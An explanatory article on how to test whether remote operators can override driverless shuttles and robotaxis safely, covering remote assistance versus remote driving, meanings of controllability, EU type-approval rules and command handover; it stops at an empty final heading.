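# Testing whether a remote operator can override an automated vehicle without losing control of it

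## What remote override is and what controllability means

Remote override is a command from outside an automated vehicle that replaces, changes or ends what the vehicle's driving software would otherwise do. Companies that run driverless taxis, shuttles and trucks keep operators on duty to give such commands, because the software still cannot handle some situations, such as roadworks that close a lane or a van blocking the way. The operator, who may be hundreds of kilometres away, then stops the vehicle, tells it how to proceed or, in some systems, steers it. Overriding the software can itself be dangerous, because a command can arrive late, the connection can drop halfway through a manoeuvre, or the operator can misread what the vehicle has done. Testers must show that the vehicle stays under control in all these cases. The first obstacle is that engineers use both "override" and "control"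 to mean several different things.

### The vehicle, the link and the operator station

A remote operation system consists of an operator station, a communication link and a vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) takes this scheme from robotics, where the parts are an operator interface, a communication link and a robot. The operator station is a desk with screens and controls, which may be a mouse and keyboard or a steering wheel and pedals. The link is a radio connection over a network such as 5G. It carries video and status reports to the operator and commands to the vehicle, and the delay in each direction is called latency.

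Many of these vehicles also carry an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together can do the whole task of driving under stated conditions. Those conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, are its operational design domain (ODD). The technical name for the task is the dynamic driving task. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, divides it by time scale. Operational functions, such as steering to keep within a lane, run over milliseconds. Tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or accepting a gap in traffic, run over seconds. Choosing the destination is not part of the task. An extra third of a second of delay in a remote command hardly disturbs a decision that takes several seconds, but it can spoil a steering correction.

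### Three kinds of override

Suppose a driverless shuttle is carrying passengers at 30 km/h along a street with one lane in each direction, and a delivery van is blocking its lane. The shuttle can pass only by entering the oncoming lane, which its ADS will not do unprompted. It covers 8.3 metres every second, and if it brakes gently enough for standing passengers, at say 2 m/s², it needs about 17 metres to stop. A remote operator could intervene in three different ways.

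A remote operator can tell the shuttle to stop or deactivate its automated driving system (ADS). A stop request normally starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle automatically brings itself to a halt where the risk is lowest. The stable, stopped state at the end is called the minimal risk condition. Deactivating the ADS is harsher because it leaves a moving vehicle with nothing controlling it unless another system applies the brakes. With either command, it matters where the shuttle stops. The shuttle travels another four metres for every half second between the operator's decision and the brakes' response, and if it stops across a junction, it creates a new hazard even though it has obeyed the command. Brettin and colleagues warn that a stop, or even a minimal risk manoeuvre, does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

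The operator can also replace a decision made by the ADS while leaving it to drive. Suppose the shuttle has stopped behind the van, and the ADS is treating the van as the tail of a queue. The operator sees someone unloading parcels, concludes that the van won't move soon, and approves a path around it. The ADS then drives that path, steering, checking for oncoming traffic and waiting if a cyclist appears. Seven US companies, including Aurora (2026), described the work of their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward J. Markey. The letter from Motional, a robotaxi company, describes a very similar case. Its agents can suggest two successive lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area, and the ADS carries out the manoeuvre only if it finds the way clear at that moment.

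The operator can also take over the steering and pedals. They watch the street on a screen, turn a wheel, see the result a moment later and correct. This makes the operator part of the control loop, along with the delay in both directions. Under the original 2022 text of the EU regulation, a "remote intervention operator" may stop and redirect a vehicle in certain ways but may never drive it.

A test record of "override successful in 20 of 20 runs" is almost useless if it omits the kind of override. Twenty clean stops on a test track are no evidence that an operator can steer around a van using delayed video. If the operator clicks "approve" and the vehicle then passes the van smoothly, that is mostly evidence about the ADS. The measurements also depend on the kind of override. A stopping test measures the stopping distance, the deceleration and where the vehicle comes to rest. A redirection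 test has to include bad instructions as well as good ones, because the ADS should reject the bad ones. When the operator drives, the test covers the operator and the network as well as the vehicle, so a result from one skilled operator on one good connection may not hold for other operators or connections.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

The usual reference for this vocabulary is J3016, the taxonomy of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In the J3016 wording that Brettin and colleagues quote, remote assistance means that a distant person provides "information or advice" when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the driving task, including braking, steering and accelerating. A vehicle needs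 an ADS to receive remote assistance, but not to be driven remotely.

In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) conclude from the definitions that the ADS performs the driving task at all times during remote assistance, so the human faces no real-time demand. On J3016's scale of automation from 0 to 5, assistance exists only at levels 4 and 5, where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If a level 4 vehicle gets stuck and a person has to drive it out remotely, Bogdoll and colleagues classify it as level 1 or 2 for that stretch. A vehicle can therefore switch between remote assistance and remote driving during a single trip, and a test has to record when it does.

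The line between remote assistance and remote driving is also blurry. Recognising and classifying objects is part of the driving task, so a remote assistant who tells the ADS what an object is is, strictly speaking, doing part of the driving. Bogdoll and colleagues note this contradiction but still classify such systems as assistance. In one case in Austin, Texas, a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated, an agent in Michigan answered "No". That answer led the robotaxi to drive past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

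May Mobility, another of the seven companies, told the senator that its agents are incapable of overriding the vehicle. That may well be true if overriding means seizing the controls, but in the wider sense, an answer or suggestion that changes the vehicle's behaviour is also an override and needs testing as one. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records that every company claimed its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, and cites the school bus as a reason for doubt. The doubt seems fair, although an ADS can check a suggested path against a cyclist that its sensors detect. It has much less basis for checking the reply when it asked the question because it could not tell the answer, and a wrong reply does the most harm in that situation.

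Job titles are a poor guide to how much control a remote operator has. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that British standards and companies used the terms inconsistently, and proposed distinguishing remote vehicle assistance from remote control by how much control the person has. Five years later, Zoox calls its staff "TeleGuidance tacticians", while Motional denies having remote assistance operators and says it uses "Remote Vehicle Assistance". Testers can learn more by asking for the list of commands that the operator station can send.

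### Who uses which

Most driverless services in the United States rely on remote assistance. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox all wrote that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo reported a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time. That ratio, over 40 vehicles per agent, is workable only because agents answer requests and do not watch particular cars. However, Waymo has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent at the operator station can prompt a stopped car to creep from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h), at fixed steering angles. At the time of Waymo's letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

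Tesla goes further by allowing its operators, as a last resort, to take direct control of a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla's letter gives the condition for taking over in two ways, once as a speed of 2 mph or less and once as a standstill. These call for different tests, because taking over a rolling vehicle is different from taking over a stationary one.

Other companies make remote driving the service itself. Vay has run a car-sharing business in central Las Vegas since January 2024 and counted more than 17,000 trips in its first 18 months (Vay, 2025). Its area includes the Strip. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in December that a fully driverless service had just begun there. In Germany, an ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025, and heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled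 cars* (2025) describes a five-year trial phase on public roads.

### Four meanings of controllability

"Controllability" is easier to misunderstand than "override" because it is an established technical term in several disciplines. A control engineer, an interface designer and a safety engineer can agree that a shuttle must be controllable and then each test a different property.

In control theory the word describes what commands can achieve in principle: a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other. A simple model of the shuttle shows how little this promises. Let y be its sideways distance from the middle of the lane, θ its small heading angle relative to the lane, v its speed, L its wheelbase and δ the steering angle. Then

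y′ = vθ and θ′ = vδ/L,

where the prime marks the rate of change. Steering changes the heading, and the heading changes the position. The standard test puts the direct effect of the input and its effect one step later into a matrix and asks whether the determinant differs from zero. Here its size is v³/L², so the shuttle is controllable whenever it moves. Now delay every steering command by a second, or by ten. The shuttle drifts for that long under the old commands, and after that the new ones can still bring it to any position and heading. The verdict does not change, because the definition sets no deadline and does not care what the vehicle runs over on the way. Brettin and colleagues work with a notion close to this one, in which controllability is lost when interaction with the vehicle can no longer bring it to a desired location.

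Ergonomics, the study of how people work with equipment, defines controllability in terms of the user. In the ISO 9241 standard for interactive systems, it means that the user keeps control of the interface and the interaction, including its speed and sequence. An operator station meets this requirement if the operator can, for example, pause a dialogue, go back a step or cancel a path before the shuttle sets off. The requirement does not cover whether the shuttle grips the road or stays in its lane.

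ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses "controllability" to mean people's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time when something malfunctions. These people may be the driver, the passengers or others nearby. The standard grades controllability in classes, which feed into the rating of the hazard. In an ordinary car, avoiding harm depends mostly on the driver. The shuttle has no driver, so it depends largely on the cyclist beside it or the motorist behind it. The remote operator can help only if the warning arrives early enough and the operator reacts in time.

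The fourth, plain meaning is that the vehicle's path and speed stay within safe limits during and after an override. This meaning applies below unless another is named.

One case separates these meanings. An operator is driving the shuttle remotely at 30 km/h, and the road bends with a radius of 50 metres. The lane is 3 metres wide and the shuttle 2.1, which leaves 45 centimetres on each side. If the steering command takes effect late by a time τ, the shuttle runs straight on while the lane curves away, and its sideways error is roughly

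(vτ)² / 2R,

with R the radius of the bend. A delay of 0.3 seconds costs 6 centimetres. A full second costs 69, and the shuttle has left its lane after about 0.8 seconds. One second would be long for the network alone, but the chain from camera image through human reaction to steering motor can plausibly use it up. The error also grows with the square of the delay, so a system that looks comfortable at 0.3 seconds gives little warning of how it will behave at three times that.

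In this case the shuttle receives and carries out every command, so it passes the control theorist's test. It may also pass the ergonomic test, since the operator chose each action and its order. If the lateness came from a fault and an oncoming driver had room and time to move over, a safety engineer could rate the event as controllable in the ISO 26262 sense, because a person averted the harm. But the shuttle failed in the plain sense when its wheels crossed the line.

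The shuttle could also drive flawlessly while the operator has almost no control over the interaction. For example, the operator station might offer only one path around the van and no way to cancel it after approval. The shuttle could still follow that path every time without exceeding any of its limits.

The plain sense also has a weakness, because controllability can't be measured until someone states the limits. For the shuttle, these might be a minimum gap to the van, a maximum deceleration that keeps standing passengers from falling, and a boundary that the wheels may not cross. The limits also need an end point. If the operator clears the van perfectly but returns control to the ADS while the shuttle is still in the oncoming lane, what the shuttle does in the next few seconds is still part of the test.

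## What vehicle approval rules require to be tested

A manufacturer that wants to sell a driverless shuttle in the European Union needs type approval, an authority's certification that the design meets the rules. For the automated driving system (ADS), those rules are in the European Commission's Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed hubs, and cars that park themselves. Annex II contains the performance requirements, and Annex III describes how the type-approval authority checks them by assessing the manufacturer's documents, auditing its safety management and testing the vehicle. A technical service, a testing body acting for the authority, can perform or witness the tests. The regulation requires tests in which a remote operator overrides the vehicle, but it covers them in a single sentence, so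 a tester has to work out the rest from other clauses.

### What the remote operator may do

Article 2(24) lists the powers of an operator on board the vehicle. Article 2(25) gives the same powers to a "remote intervention operator", a person outside the vehicle, as long as it is safe to use them remotely.

| Command | When the operator may give it | Example with the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Activate, re-initialise or deactivate the ADS | No condition given | Restarting the ADS after a software fault |
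| Request a minimal risk manoeuvre | No condition given | Stopping the shuttle because there is smoke in the cabin |
| Confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes | Vehicle at a standstill | Approving a path around the parked van |
| Request a move at no more than 6 km/h | At a standstill after a minimal risk manoeuvre | Clearing a junction where the shuttle has stopped |
| Choose or change the route or the stops | No condition given | Sending the shuttle down another street |
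| Assist passengers | In "duly identified situations" | Talking to a passenger who feels ill |

The automated driving system (ADS) drives throughout, and the operator is not allowed to. The operator watching the shuttle behind the van can approve a path only if the ADS has proposed it and the shuttle is standing still, and they cannot draw their own. Delay matters most for the only three commands that can change what a moving vehicle does: deactivating the ADS, requesting a stop, and changing the route or stops.

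Article 2 allows an operator to deactivate the ADS but also requires the ADS to continue driving, which it cannot do if the operator switches it off at 30 km/h. The sensible interpretation is that deactivation takes effect only at a standstill. The regulation imposes that condition on "dual mode" vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can switch between manual and automated driving, but not on shuttles without a driver's seat. A tester should therefore send the deactivation command to such a shuttle while it is moving on a closed track and record what happens.

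Annex II allows a person to drive the vehicle from outside only for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The person must use a remote control, drive at no more than 6 km/h, stay within 10 metres of the vehicle and see it directly. Unless something has failed, the ADS must keep detecting obstacles and help the person stop in time. An operator in an office therefore may not drive the vehicle.

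### The override test without a fault

Under point 4.1.1 of Annex III, Part 2, the authority has to verify the ADS while everything is working, by testing selected functions on a track and checking its overall behaviour in real traffic. These tests must include "scenarios whereby the ADS is overridden by the remote intervention operator", if there is one.

Part 3 of the annex lists the minimum test scenarios, such as keeping in lane, changing lanes, avoiding pedestrians and parking. None involves a remote override. Point 4.1.1 allows scenarios from outside the list, but the authority and the manufacturer have to devise them.

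They also have to work out what counts as a pass. Under point 4.1.1.1, the results must match the manufacturer's description of the ADS and meet the performance requirements. The description must explain the types of situation in which the ADS will request support, how it makes the request and what happens if the request fails. The manufacturer therefore writes much of the standard that the authority uses to judge its vehicle. The regulation sets no maximum delay between a remote command and the vehicle's response, and no minimum number of runs or operators.

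Some of the general limits in Annex II apply to an override. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, Annex II caps the combined horizontal acceleration at 2.4 m/s² and its rate of change at 5 m/s³, though it allows more in an emergency. For a minimal risk manoeuvre, the aim is to brake at no more than 4 m/s², with harder braking allowed after a severe failure. The braking distance from speed v at a constant deceleration a is v²/2a, so a shuttle told to stop from 30 km/h would need 14.5 metres at the passenger limit and 8.7 metres at the manoeuvre limit. The regulation does not specify whether a stop requested remotely counts as an emergency, so either limit could apply.

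Neither figure includes the time the command takes to arrive. A shuttle that responded three seconds late would travel another 25 metres without breaking any numerical limit. An authority could still refuse approval by arguing that the risk was unreasonable, but it would have no number in the regulation to support that argument.

The words "if applicable" in the override sentence may also exempt some vehicles from the test. Article 2 defines the remote intervention operator as someone with a role in the manufacturer's safety concept, which describes the measures that keep the vehicle safe. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the test does not apply because its vehicle is safe without remote help and its remote staff only keep traffic moving. That would be a poor reason to skip the test, because the remote agent in Austin who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was also there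 to help a stationary vehicle move on.

### What "overridden" means if the operator may not drive

A driver overrides an automated system by braking or turning the wheel. A remote intervention operator may do neither, and the regulation does not define "overridden". The word may be left over from rules written for cars with drivers. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), a July 2021 draft of the regulation's annexes, includes margin comments from governments and industry. In its comments, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) pointed out that the audit requirements were a copy of UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, and still contained rules about handing over to a driver.

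At that stage the sentence required tests in which a "supervision centre" overrode the ADS, but the draft's definition of a supervision centre was blank. JAMA asked how anyone could run such a test on a track. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, replied that industry could help identify situations in which the ADS would normally contact the control centre. It added that testers could redirect the request to a simulated centre if no real one existed yet.

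Under the JRC's approach, an override is the operator's answer to a request from the vehicle, such as approving the path around the van. A test built on this approach would miss the case where an operator notices smoke in the cabin and stops the shuttle without being asked. A simulated control centre also leaves out the real screens, network and staff, so the test mainly shows how the vehicle responds to a command that arrives correctly.

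A narrower interpretation is that overriding the ADS means stopping it or switching it off. Two texts from 2026 suggest this reading. In the new EU test for valet parking, the car is in a minimal risk condition after the override, so it must have stopped. In May 2026, the United Kingdom also proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction to UN Regulation No 157, according to *UN R157* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules.

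Under the narrow interpretation, a manufacturer could satisfy point 4.1.1 with a few successful stops on a track, without showing what the shuttle does when an operator approves a bad path. The broader interpretation treats any command that changes the behaviour of the ADS as an override. Point 4.1.1 does not exclude this interpretation, which suits the purpose of the test better because Article 2 gives the operator all of these commands and each can fail differently. The safe course is to test every command from the operator station that affects the vehicle's motion.

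### Tests with a fault, and the combination that no clause requires

Under point 4.1.2, testers imitate the failure of a single unit by applying the signals that the broken unit would produce, a form of fault injection. They might, for example, make a speed sensor report that a moving shuttle is standing still. In its comments on the draft, the French shuttle maker Navya said that a technical service could find this difficult because it might need special parts or a test bench.

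The authority must verify that the fault tests include "aspects that may have an impact on vehicle controllability and user information". The regulation gives interaction with the remote operator as an example of user information, but it does not define controllability. An assessor may well think of the ISO 26262 meaning, people's ability to avoid harm, because the regulation requires assessors to be competent in that standard. Other parts of Annex III require the manufacturer to demonstrate that the vehicle "is safely controlled" in conditions that the tests did not cover. That phrase is closer in meaning to keeping the vehicle's path and speed within safe limits. The same run can pass under one meaning and fail under the other, so the test plan has to state which one it uses.

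Point 4.1.2.1 adds scenarios that are critical for perception, decision-making and the human-machine interface, such as connectivity problems and the absence of the remote operator. The Commission added both examples after the 2021 draft. Part 1 of the annex also requires the manufacturer's own scenarios to include failures on the remote side whenever the ADS depends on remote support.

The regulation therefore requires separate tests of overrides and faults, but no clause in the performance requirements or the test provisions requires testing an override during a fault. The fault tests must cover interaction with the remote operator, which does not necessarily imply a combined test. A warning light on the operator's screen would satisfy that wording, even if the operator never sent a command.

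The omission matters because an override often puts the vehicle where its usual response to a fault is dangerous. Suppose the operator approves the path around the van, and the shuttle drives 25 metres in the oncoming lane at 15 km/h, which takes six seconds. If a sensor fails in that time, the ADS may start a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop facing the oncoming traffic. The shuttle could already have passed both required tests, one by driving around the van with every sensor working and the other by stopping in its own lane after a sensor failed.

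The fault can also come first. The shuttle may already be braking because of it when the operator, who has not yet noticed, sends a new route. The regulation does not specify whether the shuttle should then keep braking or follow the new route.

An authority can close this gap itself by requesting tests on any specific point that arises from its assessment, or by adding scenarios that belong to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The 2021 draft barred authorities from checking several simultaneous failures. The final point 4.1.2 does not bar this, although a model results sheet in the same annex still refers to a "single failure". A test that combines one override with one fault is allowed under even the strictest of these wordings, because an override is not a failure.

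### Whose misunderstanding the hazard analysis covers

Before the tests, the manufacturer has to analyse how the ADS will avoid or reduce hazards. It can work backwards from an accident to possible causes, as in a fault tree, or forwards from the failure of each part to its effects. The authority inspects the analysis and makes spot checks. Point 3.5.5.3 lists the minimum topics the analysis must cover, three of which concern the remote operator.

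The clearest item, (vi), covers foreseeable misuse, as well as mistakes and misunderstandings by the operator, passengers or other road users, and gives "unintentional override" as an example. An operator who handles several shuttles and stops the wrong one would be such a case. Item (viii), which was not in the 2021 draft, covers problems with the remote operator and loss of connectivity.

Item (iii) covers situations in which the ADS may create unreasonable risks because of "operational disturbances". One of its examples, "lack of understanding of the reaction from the operator/remote operator", is ambiguous. It could mean that the ADS fails to interpret the operator's actions correctly. For example, the operator approves the path, then sees a cyclist and presses cancel, but the ADS applies the cancellation to a later part of the route. The phrase could also mean that the operator misunderstands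 what the ADS is doing, for example by assuming that the shuttle has stopped for the cyclist when it has lost its position on the map.

The wording favours the first meaning, a failure by the ADS. "The reaction from the operator" most naturally means the operator's own reaction. The neighbouring examples, which include wrong comprehension of the vehicle's surroundings and inadequate control, are also failures of the ADS. Item (vi) already covers misunderstandings by the operator, so the second meaning would largely repeat it. However, the clumsy wording was already in the 2021 draft, and none of the comments on that draft clarified it, so the choice of preposition may be weak evidence.

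The answer hardly matters for the hazard analysis, since items (iii) and (vi) together cover both errors, but it does affect testing. A tester can check whether the ADS understands the operator without human subjects, by sending awkward commands such as a late cancellation or two contradictory instructions. To find out whether operators understand the ADS, the tester has to put people in front of the screens and ask them what the vehicle is doing. The regulation mentions "testing with real end users" as one possible way to validate the safety concept, but it does not require such a trial with remote operators.

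### The override test for valet parking

The EU's most detailed override test applies to cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added it in March 2026, in a new Annex V on automated valet parking. Driverless vehicles had until then been limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and the European Commission wanted to lift that limit for valet parking first. The amendment left points 4.1.1 and 4.1.2 unchanged but rewrote the definitions of operational and tactical functions, which no longer mention milliseconds or seconds.

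Point 8.2.2 of Annex V contains two tests, and both start with the car driving itself. In the test from outside the car, the tester performs these steps:

1. Perform the override action.
2. Leave the minimal risk condition.

The car must stop between the two steps, although the procedure omits this. The procedure also does not specify who performs the override. It could be the owner with a phone, a garage attendant at an emergency button or a remote operator at a desk, and each would use a different connection with a different delay.

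For the second step, point 6.3 of Annex V permits the car to leave the minimal risk condition if a driver switches it to manual mode and drives it away. Annex II, which also applies, allows any driverless vehicle to leave that condition once its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A tester could therefore finish the procedure either by driving the car away manually or by letting it resume. Only letting it resume tests whether the car can safely start driving itself again after an override.

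For the test from inside the car, the steps are:

1. Intervene with the driving equipment or controls, for example by pressing the brake.
2. Check that the driving task continues in line with the strategy that the manufacturer has declared.

These rules do not require an override to end in a stop. The result depends on what the manufacturer has declared, so two cars could react differently to the same press of the brake pedal and both pass.

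The manufacturer selects the scenarios relevant to the car's ODD, and the approval authority sets the pass or fail criteria. The authority must base them on Annex II, the traffic scenarios in Annex III and Annex V itself. It can also require more scenarios. This is clearer than the text for other driverless vehicles, which specifies what the criteria must be based on but not who sets them. But it also lets authorities in different countries set different criteria for the same test.

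The criteria matter because Annex V allows speeds of up to 30 km/h. If a car responds half a second after the override action and then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops within 2.4 metres from 10 km/h but needs almost 13 metres from 30 km/h. If someone presses the button because a child is standing 5 metres in front of the car, the car stops in time only at the lower speed. Annex V separately requires the car to avoid collisions by itself, so the override is not the child's only protection. But the car would complete the two steps of the procedure at either speed. An authority that wants to distinguish the two cases has to set a stopping distance and test at the highest speed that the manufacturer has specified.

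Annex V, like Annex III, treats overrides and failures separately. Its own failure tests include one for a lost wireless connection, but none involves an override.

### Who performs the tests

The JRC's first guidance document on the regulation, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), is voluntary and offers no guidance on the requirements for human-machine interaction. A first addendum, published in early 2025, covers safety management systems and remote management. A second addendum, also titled *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), covers testing. It reprints the sentence on overrides without explaining what "overridden" means.

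The second addendum makes it clearer who does what. The manufacturer carries out most of the tests and presents the evidence. The authority checks that the evidence is correct and complete, agrees on the test parameters, and selects which tests it or its technical service will conduct or witness. The authority must conduct some physical tests, but Ciuffo and colleagues let it decide how extensive they should be.

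The JRC treats the minimum list of tests in Part 3 as a pool from which the authority can choose. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which obliges the authority to conduct or witness "at least the following tests". That wording seems to mean all the relevant tests. Under the guidance, the regulation prevails in a conflict.

Override tests, by contrast, come under Part 2, which describes the authority's own verification. The authority must request these tests, and the technical service must perform or witness them. The regulation uses the plural "scenarios", so a single run would be hard to defend, but the authority otherwise decides how extensive the tests should be. Watching two stops in good weather would comply with point 4.1.1, as would testing every command at several speeds and with a deliberately slow connection.

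Point 4.2 also allows simulation for verifying the safety concept, especially for scenarios that are difficult to create on a track, if the manufacturer shows that the simulation matches physical tests. A fault during an overtaking manoeuvre with oncoming traffic is one such scenario. The override tests in point 4.1.1 must still include a real vehicle, because that point requires testing on a track and in real driving conditions.

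### The UN texts and their unsettled vocabulary

Many countries outside the EU base their vehicle rules on texts from WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations. WP.29 was due to vote on two texts on automated driving in June 2026. One is a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval. The other is a global technical regulation with matching content, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

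Neither draft is likely to supply the numbers that the EU rules lack. The Japanese co-chair of the responsible working group told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The global text requires manufacturers to support theirs with virtual, track and real-world testing (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). This approach lets a manufacturer tailor its evidence to the commands its remote operators actually use, but it gives assessors no common standard for comparing one manufacturer's override with another's.

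The UN texts also lack settled terms for what remote staff do. The UN Regulation put forward for the June vote refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a proposal for a second version summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal calls for definitions of the types of remote support that clearly distinguish remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention. It offers definitions developed alongside ISO 26361, a planned international specification.

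A proposed change to the UN guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would replace a statement that the working group had not reached consensus on definitions with an explanation that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were never meant to differ. Both terms would cover cases in which the ADS needs support with tactical functions, such as deciding whether to pass a van, while it continues to perform the whole driving task. The new text would also refer readers to the EU regulation and the forthcoming ISO/PAS 26361.

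That wording has the same weakness as the JRC's 2021 suggestion. It describes an ADS that needs help, so it does not obviously cover an operator who steps in when the ADS has detected no problem. The operator and the ADS disagree in these overrides, and a test programme that takes its scenarios from the UN definition could leave them out.

### National rules

EU type approval covers the vehicle, and member states keep the right to regulate how it operates in traffic. Ciuffo and colleagues note that local transport authorities may ask a service operator to demonstrate that the whole service is safe, as long as their requests do not duplicate or contradict the EU requirements. This demonstration can cover staffing and training. According to DGITM (2024), the French government's transport directorate, a decree of August 2022 governs the authorisation of remote operators in France. The decree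 distinguishes the operator who carries out interventions from a supervisor who checks that staff follow the procedures.

Germany's ordinance of December 2025 concerns remote driving, which Article 2 forbids a remote intervention operator to do. Different rules can therefore apply when a remote operator gets a vehicle past a delivery van. If the operator approves a path proposed by the shuttle's ADS, the EU's override test is relevant. If an operator in Germany steers a car around the van from a distance, that is remote driving under the ordinance, and the EU's override test does not cover it.

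## How control passes between the automated system and the operator

An override begins when the operator and the shuttle connect, and it ends when the automated driving system (ADS) is driving without help again. When an operator sends the shuttle around the parked van, clicking "approve" takes up only a moment of that time. The shuttle also has to verify the sender, check the command, rank it against other commands, carry it out and report back. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

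### One override from start to finish

Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, timed a complete override in simulation. A vehicle stopped because its ADS had classed smoke from a manhole as an obstacle. After 25 seconds at a standstill, the ADS requested help. The operator studied the scene for 26 seconds, then extended the vehicle's driving limit to a point beyond the smoke. The ADS planned a path to the new limit, and the operator approved it four seconds later. After another 17 seconds, with the smoke behind the vehicle, the operator handed control back to the ADS. The exchange took 47 seconds from request to return, and the vehicle stood still for the first 30.

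A timer like this one would also trigger at a long red light, so Le Large and colleagues suggest a longer wait near traffic lights. It would never trigger in a moving vehicle. According to Lu, Zhong and Shi, in *Teleoperation Technologies for Enhancing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, the ADS determines when a session is necessary under Germany's 2021 rules, and the control centre may open one itself only in exceptional cases such as a cyberattack. Test runs should cover sessions started by the ADS and by the control centre, including a stop for smoke in the cabin that the operator makes without a request from the ADS.

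The identity check comes next. The European Commission's regulation requires protection against unauthorised access under UN Regulation No 155, which covers vehicle cyber security. But a login can't prevent an authorised operator from commanding the wrong shuttle, so each command should name the vehicle it is for.

The table models the rest of the override as a state machine, in which the system is always in one of a few states and changes state only under set conditions. The time limits are examples for the shuttle, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

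| Transition | Condition | Example time limit | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving → connected | The ADS requests help or the operator opens a session, and both identities are valid | 10 s after a request | The operator connects to the wrong shuttle |
| Connected → checking | A command arrives with a vehicle name, a number and a sending time | 1 s after sending | An old command passes as a new one |
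| Checking → executing | The command passes every check, and no higher-ranking command is active | 0.2 s | The ADS accepts a dangerous path |
| Checking → connected | The command fails a check, and the station shows why | 0.2 s plus network delay | The operator does not notice the refusal |
| Executing → returning | The shuttle is back in its lane, and the ADS has a valid path | 30 s after setting off | The handover begins in the oncoming lane |
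| Returning → driving | The operator releases control, and the ADS confirms that it is driving | 2 s | Two controllers are active, or none |
| Any moving state → stopping | A stop command, a serious fault or an expired time limit | Brakes respond within 0.3 s | The shuttle stops in a dangerous place |
| Stopping → connected | The shuttle is stationary, and the station shows why it stopped | 60 s for an operator to respond | The shuttle sets off before anyone has dealt with the cause |

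*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter state diagram, in which an operator can redirect or drive the vehicle only after a minimal risk manoeuvre has brought it to a standstill. If the attempt fails, the vehicle stays where it is. This avoids the hardest transition, a change of controller at speed. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes seamless switching without such a stop as "still unexplored", so a manufacturer whose operators take over moving vehicles will have to produce most of the evidence itself.

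The station and the vehicle can also be in different states. *TUM Teleoperation* (Kerbl, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software in which each side runs its own state machine. The station's states are idle, uplink (the vehicle only sends data) and teleoperation, while the vehicle has only the first two. The vehicle therefore depends on information from the station to determine whether someone is operating it. Testers should record both sides on the same clock and look for moments with two active controllers or none. At 30 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.7 metres during a 0.2-second gap without a controller.

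### Checking the command on the vehicle

The shuttle should first check that the command is meant for it, that the sender holds the current session, and that the command is permitted in its present state. It should then use the command's number to detect duplicates, which are normal in these systems. For example, the station in Le Large and colleagues' simulation sent the operator's approval continuously so that a connection error would not interrupt the manoeuvre. A shuttle that acts twice on "move forward two metres" can move four metres, but repeating "approve path 12" does no harm because the shuttle is already driving path 12 or about to.

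The sending time shows whether a command is stale. Suppose passing the van takes six seconds, and an oncoming car is 120 metres from the point where the shuttle will return to its lane. At 50 km/h the car covers 83 metres in that time, which leaves a margin of 37 metres. If the approval reaches the shuttle three seconds late, the car has travelled another 42 metres and the margin is gone, even though the operator's decision was correct when they made it. The ADS therefore has to check the gap again when it sets off, even if the command is only slightly old.

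The last check compares the requested movement with what the vehicle can do and what its sensors detect. Kerbl and colleagues put a safety module on the vehicle that can forward a command, restrict it or replace it with a safe stop. In their published version, the module handled steering and speed commands, but not yet instructions to the ADS. A restricted command needs its own message on the operator's screen. If the operator asks for 15 km/h and the shuttle passes the van at 8, it spends almost twice as long in the oncoming lane, and the operator may have judged the gap for the higher speed.

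### Choosing between competing commands

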